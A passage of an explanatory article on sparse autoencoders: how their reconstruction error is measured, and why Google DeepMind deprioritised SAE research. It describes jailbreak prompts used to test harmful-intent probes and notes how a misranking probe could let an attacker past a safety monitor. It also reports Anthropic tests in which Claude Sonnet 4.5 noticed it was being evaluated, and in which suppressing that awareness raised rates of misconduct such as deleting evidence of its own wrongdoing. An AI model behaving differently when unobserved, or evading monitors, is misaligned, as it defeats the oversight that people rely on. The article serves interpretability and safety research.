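# Reconstruction error and the move away from sparse autoencoder research

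## Sparse autoencoders and how their reconstruction error is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to study a larger one. It rewrites the numbers a language model computes internally as a short list of components, many of which a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) described the family of methods that includes SAEs as the field's most popular way of breaking a network into parts without labelled data. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority after SAEs performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks.

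In practice, an SAE never reconstructs the model's activations exactly, and part of the dispute over the method concerns what it leaves out. The size of this error is hard to state because researchers have measured it in at least four ways, and the same SAE can look almost perfect on one measure and seriously deficient on another.

### Activations, superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

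A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, and that list is the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Most of the SAEs discussed below work on the residual stream, the main channel of a transformer, which each layer reads from and adds to. (The transformer is the standard design for language models.)

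Interpreting an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the hypothesis also claims that a model combines concepts by adding their directions, and that the length of the vector along a direction gives the concept's intensity. They distinguish a weak version, in which models store some concepts this way, from a strong version, in which they store all of them this way. The weak version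 has a good deal of support, but some experiments have contradicted the strong one, at least for particular models.

Concepts stored as directions are usually called features. A space with 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. If so, some feature directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as requiring that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

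A small example shows how the second condition can hold. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours represented in only two dimensions. If the directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart and only green is present, at strength 1, a readout along the green direction gives 1, and a readout along red or blue gives −0.5. The −0.5 is interference, and a decoder that sets negative readings to zero removes it. But if red and green are both present at strength 1, each readout gives 0.5, half the true strength. The scheme therefore works as long as the colours seldom occur together.

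That condition is sparsity, and the theory depends mostly on it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, showed that small trained networks store more features than they have dimensions once the features are sparse enough. How well the features can be read back also depends on the kind of decoder. In Shi and colleagues' example of two features in one dimension, a decoder with the set-to-zero step recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

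### What a complete dictionary was supposed to provide

If the superposition hypothesis is roughly right, neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, and it may be possible to recover a better one. The task is to find many more directions than the activation has dimensions, chosen so that any given activation is the sum of a few of them. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning, and many algorithms for it already existed. Bricken and colleagues tried several and chose the SAE, a comparatively weak one, because it scales to billions of training examples and because its structure resembles a layer of the language model. That resemblance lowers the risk that the SAE extracts information the model itself could not access.

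They also set out what would make a dictionary useful. Researchers should be able to describe when each component is active and how it affects later computation, and the two descriptions should be consistent. Together, the components should account for a significant portion of what the layer does. Researchers could use such a dictionary to monitor a model for a particular feature, change the model's behaviour predictably by altering a feature's value, or show that the model used a given property of the input to reach an output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied Google DeepMind's public release of more than 400 SAEs, listed the applications people hoped for: detecting and fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour, and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents.

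The components need to cover most of the layer, and reconstruction error measures how far they fall short. If a dictionary covers everything a model represents at some layer and no component related to deception is active, that is fairly good evidence that the model is not representing deception there. If the dictionary misses a tenth of the activation, the evidence is much weaker, because deception may be represented in the missing tenth. Not every use needs such full coverage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) remarked that a faithful and readable decomposition would be worth having even if it failed to capture some of the model's computation.

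### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE has two steps. Write x for the activation and x̂ for the SAE's rebuilt version:

```
encoder:   f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
decoder:   x̂    = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec
```

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ. In the original design, σ is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The result f(x) is a list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary. Following Lieberum and colleagues, these entries are now commonly called latents, so that "feature" can refer to whatever the model itself represents. The decoder holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, sums the results and adds another constant vector. Dictionaries are large. Those in Gemma Scope have from about 16,000 to about a million latents, for activations of a few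 thousand numbers.

The reconstruction error is the vector x − x̂. Some sources call it the residual, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls it dark matter.

Training adjusts the matrices to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f(x)‖₁
```

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is the sum of all the latents' strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. This second term pushes most strengths to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without it, an SAE could rebuild its input without separating anything into meaningful parts.

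Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, whose average over tokens is called L0. This count changes in jumps, so the usual gradient methods can't optimise it directly, and the original design penalises the latents' total strength instead. That penalty also shrinks latents below their true strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the simplest case, with one latent, a true strength of 1, and λ = 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = ½, even though f = 1 would give an exact reconstruction. Newer designs avoid most of this shrinkage. For example, a TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any latent below a learned threshold.

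All of these designs trade off L0 against error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Going from 64 to 128 cut the squared error by about a quarter, and going from 64 to 32 raised it by about as much. Doubling the dictionary size while holding L0 at 64 cut the error by only an eighth.

Raising L0 can lower the error, but it makes the explanation of each token longer and harder to read. According to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of SAE tests, earlier work found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between about 20 and 200. Low error at low L0 is not a sufficient goal either. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct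 every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each possible activation, but it would explain nothing.

### Four measures of the error

**Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).** This measure compares the squared error with the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation x̄:

```
FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²
```

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than the trivial guess. Papers often report "variance explained", which is one minus the FVU.

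The measure is easy to compute and understand, but it weights every direction by how much activations vary along it, and in many models that variation is extremely uneven. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan examined, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance because of a few enormous values that appear on certain tokens. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately will score well almost regardless of how it reconstructs the others. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open Chinese model, explained 99.96 percent of the variance, but failed to reconstruct a third of the roughly 0.11 percent that lay outside the dominant direction. The distortion doesn't affect all SAEs, since the Gemma Scope SAEs have nearly the same FVU with and without the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan also propose a way to correct it during training.

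A second limitation of FVU is that it doesn't measure how the model uses the activation. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream had roughly the same FVU as SAEs on the output of individual sublayers, but did more damage to the model's predictions. They conjecture that this is because later layers get all their input from the residual stream, whereas any one sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

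Researchers measure how much an SAE's reconstruction error harms a model's predictions by splicing the SAE into the model. They first run the unmodified model on ordinary text and record its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over tokens. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. They then run the model on the same text again, replacing the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and computing the remaining layers from it. The increase in loss is the downstream loss gap. Lieberum and colleagues used it as their main measure of fidelity, under the name delta LM loss, and Delisle and Tan call it splice cost.

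The gap improves on squared error because it reflects only errors that affect predictions. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs left a smaller gap than SAEs with other activation functions at the same squared error, so the two measures do not always change together. However, the gap is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if an SAE lost a concept that matters only on rare inputs. A value such as 0.09 nats is also hard to interpret without a scale to compare it with.

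**Loss recovered.** One way to supply a scale is to ask how bad things could get. Researchers run the model a third time with the activation replaced by zeros, which they call zero ablation, and place the SAE between the two extremes:

```
loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)
```

An SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0 percent, and a perfect one scores 100 percent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this measure in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used it in 2025, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* still used it in July 2026.

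The lower end of the scale is a problem because zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed about a token up to that layer. Gao and colleagues object that the resulting loss is so high that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score. The scale also varies within a model. Where zeroing raises the loss by 9 nats, a gap of 0.09 nats gives a score of 99 percent, but the same gap would give 82 percent if zeroing some small component raised the loss by only 0.5 nats.

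Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, lost pretraining compute. A language model's loss falls along a fairly regular curve as more compute is used for pretraining, its initial training. One can therefore measure the loss of the model with the SAE spliced in, then use the curve to find how much compute a model with that loss would have needed.

They applied this measure to an SAE with 16 million latents, very large at the time, which they had trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. With the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A footnote reports that the same SAE scored 98.2 percent on "loss recovered" against zero ablation, so the missing 1.8 percent was equivalent to losing 90 percent of the pretraining compute. Sharkey and colleagues cited the 10 percent figure as evidence that reconstruction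 errors were too high. That figure is from 2024 and covers one SAE on one model. The measure is also harsh, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute.

### A worked example

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 9,216 latents, with at most 64 active on any token. The model's loss on their test text was 3.107 nats, and splicing in an SAE raised it by 0.0886 nats.

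| Measure | Result for the Gemma-2-2B SAE |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | 95.3% |
| Variance explained outside the dominant direction | 79.2% |
| Downstream loss gap | 0.0886 nats |
| Rise in perplexity | about 9% |
| Loss recovered (assuming a zero-ablation loss of 12 nats) | about 99% |
| Equivalent pretraining compute (assuming loss ∝ compute^−0.05) | about 57% |

The variance figures are averages over five training runs, and the loss gap comes from one of those runs. The last three rows are calculated from the published loss and gap.

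Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It can be thought of as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. Here it rises from about 22.4 to 24.4.

The 12 nats used to calculate "loss recovered" is an assumed value. It is the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to about 160,000 tokens, which is plausible for a model whose internal state has been erased. The score is then (12 − 3.196) / (12 − 3.107), or 99.0 percent. The exact assumption has little effect on the score, which would be 98.2 percent with 8 nats and 99.5 percent with 20.

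The compute row is an even rougher estimate. It assumes that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The spliced model's loss is 2.85 percent higher than normal. Under that assumption, a model trained with 57 percent of the compute would have the same loss. The exponent was not fitted to this model, and a different one would give a different figure.

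The same SAE, tested on the same text, can accurately be described as recovering 99 percent of the loss, as failing to reconstruct a fifth of the activation outside one dominant direction, or (granting the assumed curve) as raising the model's loss to that of a model trained with over 40 percent less compute. These descriptions differ only because they use different denominators. For the residual stream, "loss recovered" seems less informative than the compute equivalent, because nearly every SAE that works at all will score in the high nineties. The compute equivalent does separate good SAEs from bad ones, but it requires a scaling curve for the model in question, which outsiders often lack. The plain gap in nats, together with the model's normal loss, is probably the safest figure to compare, provided that the model, layer, text and L0 are the same.

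### Probes and steering

None of these measures shows whether an SAE is useful for a particular job. Researchers test that with tasks, most of which involve detecting something in a model's activations or changing the model's behaviour.

The standard tool for detection is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts that do and do not have some property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier consists of a single direction and a threshold, and training it requires labelled examples but no SAE.

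A sparse probe does the same job with only a few SAE latents as input. In their version, Karvonen and colleagues pick the latents (typically one, two or five) whose average strength differs most between the two groups of texts, and train a linear classifier on those alone. A high score suggests that the SAE has isolated the concept, even though it was trained without the labels.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations or editing them. For instance, Bricken and colleagues held an Arabic-script latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, to check whether the latent's effect on the output matched their interpretation. Steering does not require an SAE, since researchers can also derive a direction from labelled examples.

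Reconstruction error affects some of these uses more than others. A linear probe on the original activation has access to everything the model computed at that layer, including the part an SAE would drop. A sparse probe has access only to the latents, so it can't recover relevant information that lies in the error. For steering, the effect of the error depends on the procedure. In one set of experiments, Delisle and Tan added the change in a few latents to the original activation, and in another they edited the reconstruction itself. The first procedure preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so even an SAE with a large loss gap may be good enough for steering, as long as its dictionary contains a suitable direction.

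## Google DeepMind's case for giving SAEs lower priority

For most of 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on SAEs and judged them largely by how well they reconstructed activations. In a progress update that year, the team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The researchers relied on L0 and loss recovered as metrics that were quick to compute, and they previewed a new SAE design that they described as a moderate improvement on the existing trade-off between the two.

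Those metrics left open whether an SAE finds the features a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of those features to check the SAE's dictionary against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published results from a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception by a model, SAEs should already make something possible that wasn't possible before. So they looked for a task one can describe without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with simpler methods on it.

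### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to tell whether a user's prompt asks a chat model for something harmful. Smith and colleagues chose it because they could measure success objectively, other people care about the answer, and SAEs seemed to have a chance of doing well. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. A linear probe can use every dimension of the activation, so it may pick up spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to separate the training examples. The researchers guessed that a probe limited to a few interpretable latents would pick up fewer of these and so handle new kinds of prompts better.

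The team ran the experiment on Gemma 2 9B IT, a nine-billion-parameter Google model tuned for chat. They read activations from the residual stream at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The out-of-distribution data consisted of another set of harmful requests, some internal chat data, and harmless prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake.

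The researchers then made both sets harder. They added jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals, to some harmful prompts. Most were role-play instructions, and one was a machine-generated string of text. They also embedded harmful text in innocent requests, such as a request to count its words, where the correct label is "harmless". Four jailbreaks and two types of innocent request appeared in the training data, and two more of each appeared only in the OOD data. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a jailbroken prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied. This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 OOD examples.

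The team also tried to give SAEs a fair chance. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model had been trained only on its activations from pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not from its own replies in a conversation. When the first results were disappointing, the researchers suspected that these SAEs had missed features specific to chat, so they trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and finetuned (trained further) the existing ones on the same kind of data. They also tried reinitialising some of the latents before finetuning, and adding the probe's training prompts to the data. All the versions trained on real conversations did about equally well, so the team used the finetuned ones, which were the quickest to make.

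### The linear probe won

Smith and colleagues evaluated the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. A single direction in the model's activations was enough to detect harmful intent, even with jailbreaks that were not in the probe's training data.

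Probes that used a single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data improved these probes considerably, and the best single latent sometimes came close to the linear probe on out-of-distribution prompts but did not match it.

The team then let the sparse probes use between 2 and 50 latents. They picked the latents either by the difference in average strength between harmful and harmless prompts or by a regression that penalises the use of many latents, and both methods gave similar results. Five or more latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. The probes also did nearly perfectly on validation prompts. On OOD prompts they did distinctly worse, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Finetuning on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

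The experiment could hardly have shown an advantage for SAEs, because the linear probe scored 0.999 on OOD prompts and a perfect sparse probe could have beaten it by at most 0.001. It also tested only one concept in one layer of one model. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse, where it helped to take each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues found that doing this made little difference. They suspect that Gemma concentrates information about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn, so a probe gains little from the rest of the prompt.

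### A probe on the reconstruction

A sparse probe can underperform because the SAE has dropped information, which is reconstruction error, or because the SAE has kept the information but spread it over more latents than the probe may use. To isolate reconstruction error, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's output instead of the original activation.

Suppose the probe reads along a direction w. Using x for the activation, x̂ for the reconstruction, fᵢ for the strength of latent i and dᵢ for its direction in the decoder, the reading splits up like this:

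```
w · x  =  w · x̂  +  w · (x − x̂)
w · x̂  =  Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)  +  w · b_dec
```

The second line shows that a probe on the reconstruction can use every active latent rather than only a few, but it can't use w · (x − x̂), the part of the reading that comes from the reconstruction error. The table gives the linear probe's scores on the original activation, then how much lower the probes on reconstructions scored.

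| | Training | Same kind, held out | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation (AUROC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Shortfall with the original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Shortfall with the finetuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Smith and colleagues give no unit for the shortfalls, but they are presumably differences in AUROC, the only score they name for probes. If so, the linear probe on the original activation ranks at most 1 in 1,000 pairs of OOD prompts in the wrong order. The figure is about 49 in 1,000 with the original SAE's reconstruction and about 40 in 1,000 with the finetuned SAE's.

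The researchers describe this result as "significantly worse" in their summary and as "slightly worse" in their discussion. Either description can be defended, because an AUROC of 0.95 is good by most standards but the number of misranked pairs has risen at least fortyfold. How much that matters for a safety monitor depends on which prompts are misranked, and AUROC does not show this. A probe would score 0.95 if it placed one harmful prompt in 20 below every harmless one and ranked the rest perfectly. If those prompts all used the same jailbreak, an attacker who found it could get past the monitor.

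The SAE's reconstruction error barely affected the probe's performance on prompts like the training data, but it reduced performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. The SAE may reconstruct unfamiliar prompts less accurately along the direction the probe needs. Or it may weaken the reliable signal on all prompts, so that during training the probe learns to rely on other patterns, which then fail on new prompts. In that second case, the information might still be present in the reconstruction, but the probe would not have learned to use it from the training data. Training a probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts themselves would help distinguish these explanations. The DeepMind team interprets the result as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information, which is plausible but goes slightly further than the results establish.

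Finetuning the SAE reduced the OOD shortfall by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, but closed about half the gap for sparse probes. If both figures are reliable, the sparse probes improved mostly because the latents matched the concept better, and little because the reconstruction was more complete. The team describes its setup as possibly very noisy, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why the sparse probes may have failed

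Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and typical jailbreak phrasing. They had also assumed that an SAE would give each concept its own latent or small group of latents. They suggest several ways these assumptions could be wrong.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. If so, a sparse probe would miss relevant information even with a perfect SAE, whose latents corresponded exactly to the concepts the model uses. This would be a fundamental problem for using SAEs to find concepts of this kind. The category might also be vague and depend on the labellers' judgement, but then it is odd that a linear probe generalises so well.

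Alternatively, the basic concepts may exist, but the SAE may have learned them badly, or it may lack latents for some of them and have to approximate the missing directions with the latents it has. Better training might fix either problem. Finally, accidental patterns may have their own latents just as often as meaningful ones do, in which case a sparse probe would not tend to favor the meaningful ones. Removing the accidental latents would help, but the team had in effect already done this by using SAEs to find and clean up such patterns in the data, which also helped the linear probe.

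The DeepMind team guesses that a mixture of these explanations is at work. Its results give some support to the ones that attribute the problem to training, since finetuning helped and the probe on reconstructions lost accuracy, but they don't rule out the more fundamental explanation. The team also writes that it has become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on OOD data, an assumption that Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, had challenged directly.

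### The decision of March 2025

In the same post, the team announced that it was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. Smith and colleagues call the probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. They also relied on other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering.

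Neel Nanda, who leads the team, set out the reasons in a public exchange with Marks. Several attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or else lay in discovering unexpected things, and Nanda thought it should not be so hard to find good uses for a technique that worked well. SAEs had also turned out to have a number of faults:

- **Composition:** one latent stands for a combination of concepts that the model may treat separately.
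- **Absorption:** a latent for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over the case.
- **Missing features:** the dictionary has no latent for some concepts that the model represents.
- **Low sensitivity:** a latent stays silent on many texts that fit its description.

Members of the team disagreed about how much the harmful-intent result should count. Nanda would have been content if SAEs had come close to linear probes without matching them, but he thought a large gap implied a failure to find the right concepts. It didn't matter much for this purpose whether the SAE was at fault or harmful intent was not a real concept in the model.

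Reconstruction error played a minor part in the team's case. It comes up only in the probe on reconstructions and the item about missing features, and the team did not list the downstream loss gap among its reasons. Marks, in reply, did list poor reconstruction of activations as a legitimate reason to think less of SAEs. The team advised other researchers to spend much less effort in future SAE work on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out what holds SAEs back on practical tasks.

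Smith and colleagues gave SAE research lower priority without committing to give it up. They wrote that SAEs are not useless and that other people should still work on them, and they planned to keep SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. They doubted that SAEs or related methods such as transcoders would transform interpretability any time soon, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They could imagine returning to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the core problems, and they stressed how hard it is to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. In the meantime, they intended to study how models differ from one another, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

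### The pragmatic vision of December 2025

Nine months later, the Google DeepMind team explained a wider change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its earlier goal had been ambitious reverse-engineering, a near-complete account of how a network works. It now proposed to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can carry out on current models and which stand in for something they want to do with future ones. It recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and moving on to complicated ones only when those fail.

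Reconstruction error has a more definite role here than it had in March. The team lists several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, including superposition that spans layers, the growing complexity of models that use tools over many steps, and self-repair, in which a network compensates for a researcher's intervention and makes the result harder to interpret. Another obstacle on the list is that dictionary learning has significant approximation error, "which shows no signs of going away". Elsewhere in the post, the team describes approximation error as loss recovered at a given sparsity, so it mainly means the effect on the model's predictions. In another footnote, the team says that SAEs have far too much approximation error to count as reverse-engineering.

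In a footnote to the claim that the error shows no sign of going away, Google DeepMind points out that when researchers make SAEs larger, the new latents capture concepts that were previously in the error, which suggests that the error is more than interference from superposition. This is good evidence that the error contains concepts the model represents. It is weaker evidence that the error will persist, because it also means that a larger dictionary removes some of the error. To judge whether the error will persist, one would need to know how fast it falls as dictionaries grow and whether it levels off above zero, but the footnote gives no figures on either.

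The team tentatively suspects that networks have some legible structure, which captures the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. On this view, interpretability has succeeded with the legible part but made little progress on the rest. The team would accept methods that ignore the messy part or only set limits on its influence. If this view is right, some remaining error is to be expected, and a method could still identify the factors that matter most for a given behaviour. The team says its change of course does not depend on this view.

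The researchers also write in the post that they made significant tactical errors in 2024, and that they would have progressed much faster if they had used proxy tasks to guide them instead of curves of reconstruction against sparsity. They had shown that nothing broke when they applied SAEs to much larger models, and they had found designs that lowered the error. But short of zero, they had no idea how small the error needed to be or what a given value showed about what an SAE can do. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, called the reconstruction metrics "pretty mediocre" and said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

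The team had learned more from testing SAEs on tasks than from measuring reconstruction. In Nanda's summary, SAEs do well when a researcher doesn't know what is happening inside a model and wants ideas, but steering vectors and linear probes do better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. The December post likewise says the team had lowered the priority of SAE research because SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the resources the field was devoting to them. The authors doubt that they could have reached this conclusion with any confidence from reconstruction metrics. The post uses the loss gap as an argument against complete reverse-engineering, but it still bases the case for doing less SAE research on task results.

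The Google DeepMind researchers' most contentious proposal is that even ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by results on tasks rather than by approximation error. They do not consider reducing the error a good proxy task because they see no clear goal it would advance. They are still interested in SAE research with a clear goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

This proposal follows naturally from the change of aim. Reconstruction error matters to researchers who want to rule out deception at some layer, but those who want a tool for a particular job can ignore it if the tool works. Once the team had given up on near-complete coverage, it had little reason to keep judging SAEs by their error. Someone who still wants such coverage could accept all the team's task results and reasonably keep trying to reduce the error.

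Tasks also have weaknesses as a measure. Smith and colleagues had found it unexpectedly hard to draw conclusions from them, since one failure may only mean that the task suited SAEs badly, and one success may be due to a lucky choice of task. The December post warns that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss real deception. Team members also disagreed about how much basic research the field should give up for task-based work.

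### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The December post opens with an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes in detail. In one test, researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to act unethically, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80 percent of cases it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it raised the question of whether the model would behave as well when it didn't suspect a test.

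To find out, the researchers tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by steering. They picked 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to being tested, and for each one they pushed the activations the opposite way at every token. Ten directions came from SAE latents, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrastive vectors, which are much simpler to make. For one of these, the researchers ran the model on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and another announcing a real one, then subtracted the second activation from the first.

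All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of scenarios, while most of the others gave rates between 0 and 5 percent. Steering with ten randomly chosen SAE latents produced no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the scenarios without steering. The effect also varied between tests, with steering causing misbehaviour in only one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and in none of a set about financial crime.

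Google DeepMind concluded that the best method was a vector made from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs had not beaten it despite all the effort the field had put into them. The team added that in 2024, when it was still working on SAEs, it would have expected them to help with steering against such abstract concepts.

Anthropic's second experiment makes the comparison look closer. In longer simulated conversations based on 50 prompts, at least two directions increased several kinds of worrying behaviour when suppressed, one a contrastive vector and the other the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic had not designed either experiment to compare the two methods. The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand, and they gave all the SAE directions the same length but let the contrastive vectors differ. With 100 scenarios, a difference of a few percentage points is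 only a few scenarios. The results therefore support the claim that SAEs did not beat the simple vector, but they hardly show that SAEs were clearly worse. Even equal performance counts against SAEs for this purpose, because a contrastive vector needs two prompts and an SAE needs a large training run.

Reconstruction error can't directly explain the outcome, because this kind of steering edits the original activation. The comparison tests whether the dictionary contains good directions. None of the ten labels refers to an AI being evaluated, so the dictionary may have lacked the ideal direction, or the researchers may not have found it.

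### Gemma Scope 2 and later work

Later in December 2025 the team released a new set of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes it as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. To produce it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The release covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer. It also includes versions for the chat models, finetuned on those models' own replies, and some dictionaries that span several layers.

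This was consistent with the March decision, which concerned research on SAEs and not their use. In a shorter post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team said it had lowered the priority of fundamental research on such tools but hoped they would still be useful to others. Google DeepMind wanted outside researchers to use them to investigate unexpected behaviour in models, audit AI agents, and develop defences against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

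In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) still used the downstream loss gap and the fraction of variance unexplained as their main measures of fidelity, as the team had for the first Gemma Scope. They also finetuned a few SAEs to directly reduce the effect these had on the model's predictions. But they wrote that researchers have not agreed on any reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and that they were less excited than before about research into new SAE designs.

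The Google DeepMind team includes reconstruction error in its list of open problems. They write that SAEs introduce error and completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and they ask whether anyone can measure how much is missing and how much this matters in practice. This position is more open than the statement, published the same month, that the error shows no signs of going away. In the same list, they invite researchers to find practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

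The team's later work has followed this division between known concepts and discovery. Team member Arthur Conmy lists a 2026 paper on building production-ready probes for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Smith and Nanda supervised a project that used SAEs to analyse collections of text, for example to find differences between two datasets or unexpected correlations within one. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's wider AGI safety team now concentrates more on getting its work into production.

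## The case that the error is an engineering problem

Google DeepMind said the error shows no signs of going away, but the history of SAE training gives some reason to doubt that forecast. Since 2023, researchers have traced several parts of the error to specific choices in how they built or trained SAEs, and each time they removed some of it by choosing differently. None of these fixes needed a new theory of how models store concepts. An optimist can therefore expect the remaining error to have similar causes. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how much the latest fixes improve SAEs that were already good, and on whether latents become easier to interpret as the error falls.

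### Shrinkage and the activation function

The best-understood cause of the error is shrinkage, which comes from the L1 penalty that the original design places on the latents' total activation. Three designs from 2024 avoid most of this shrinkage.

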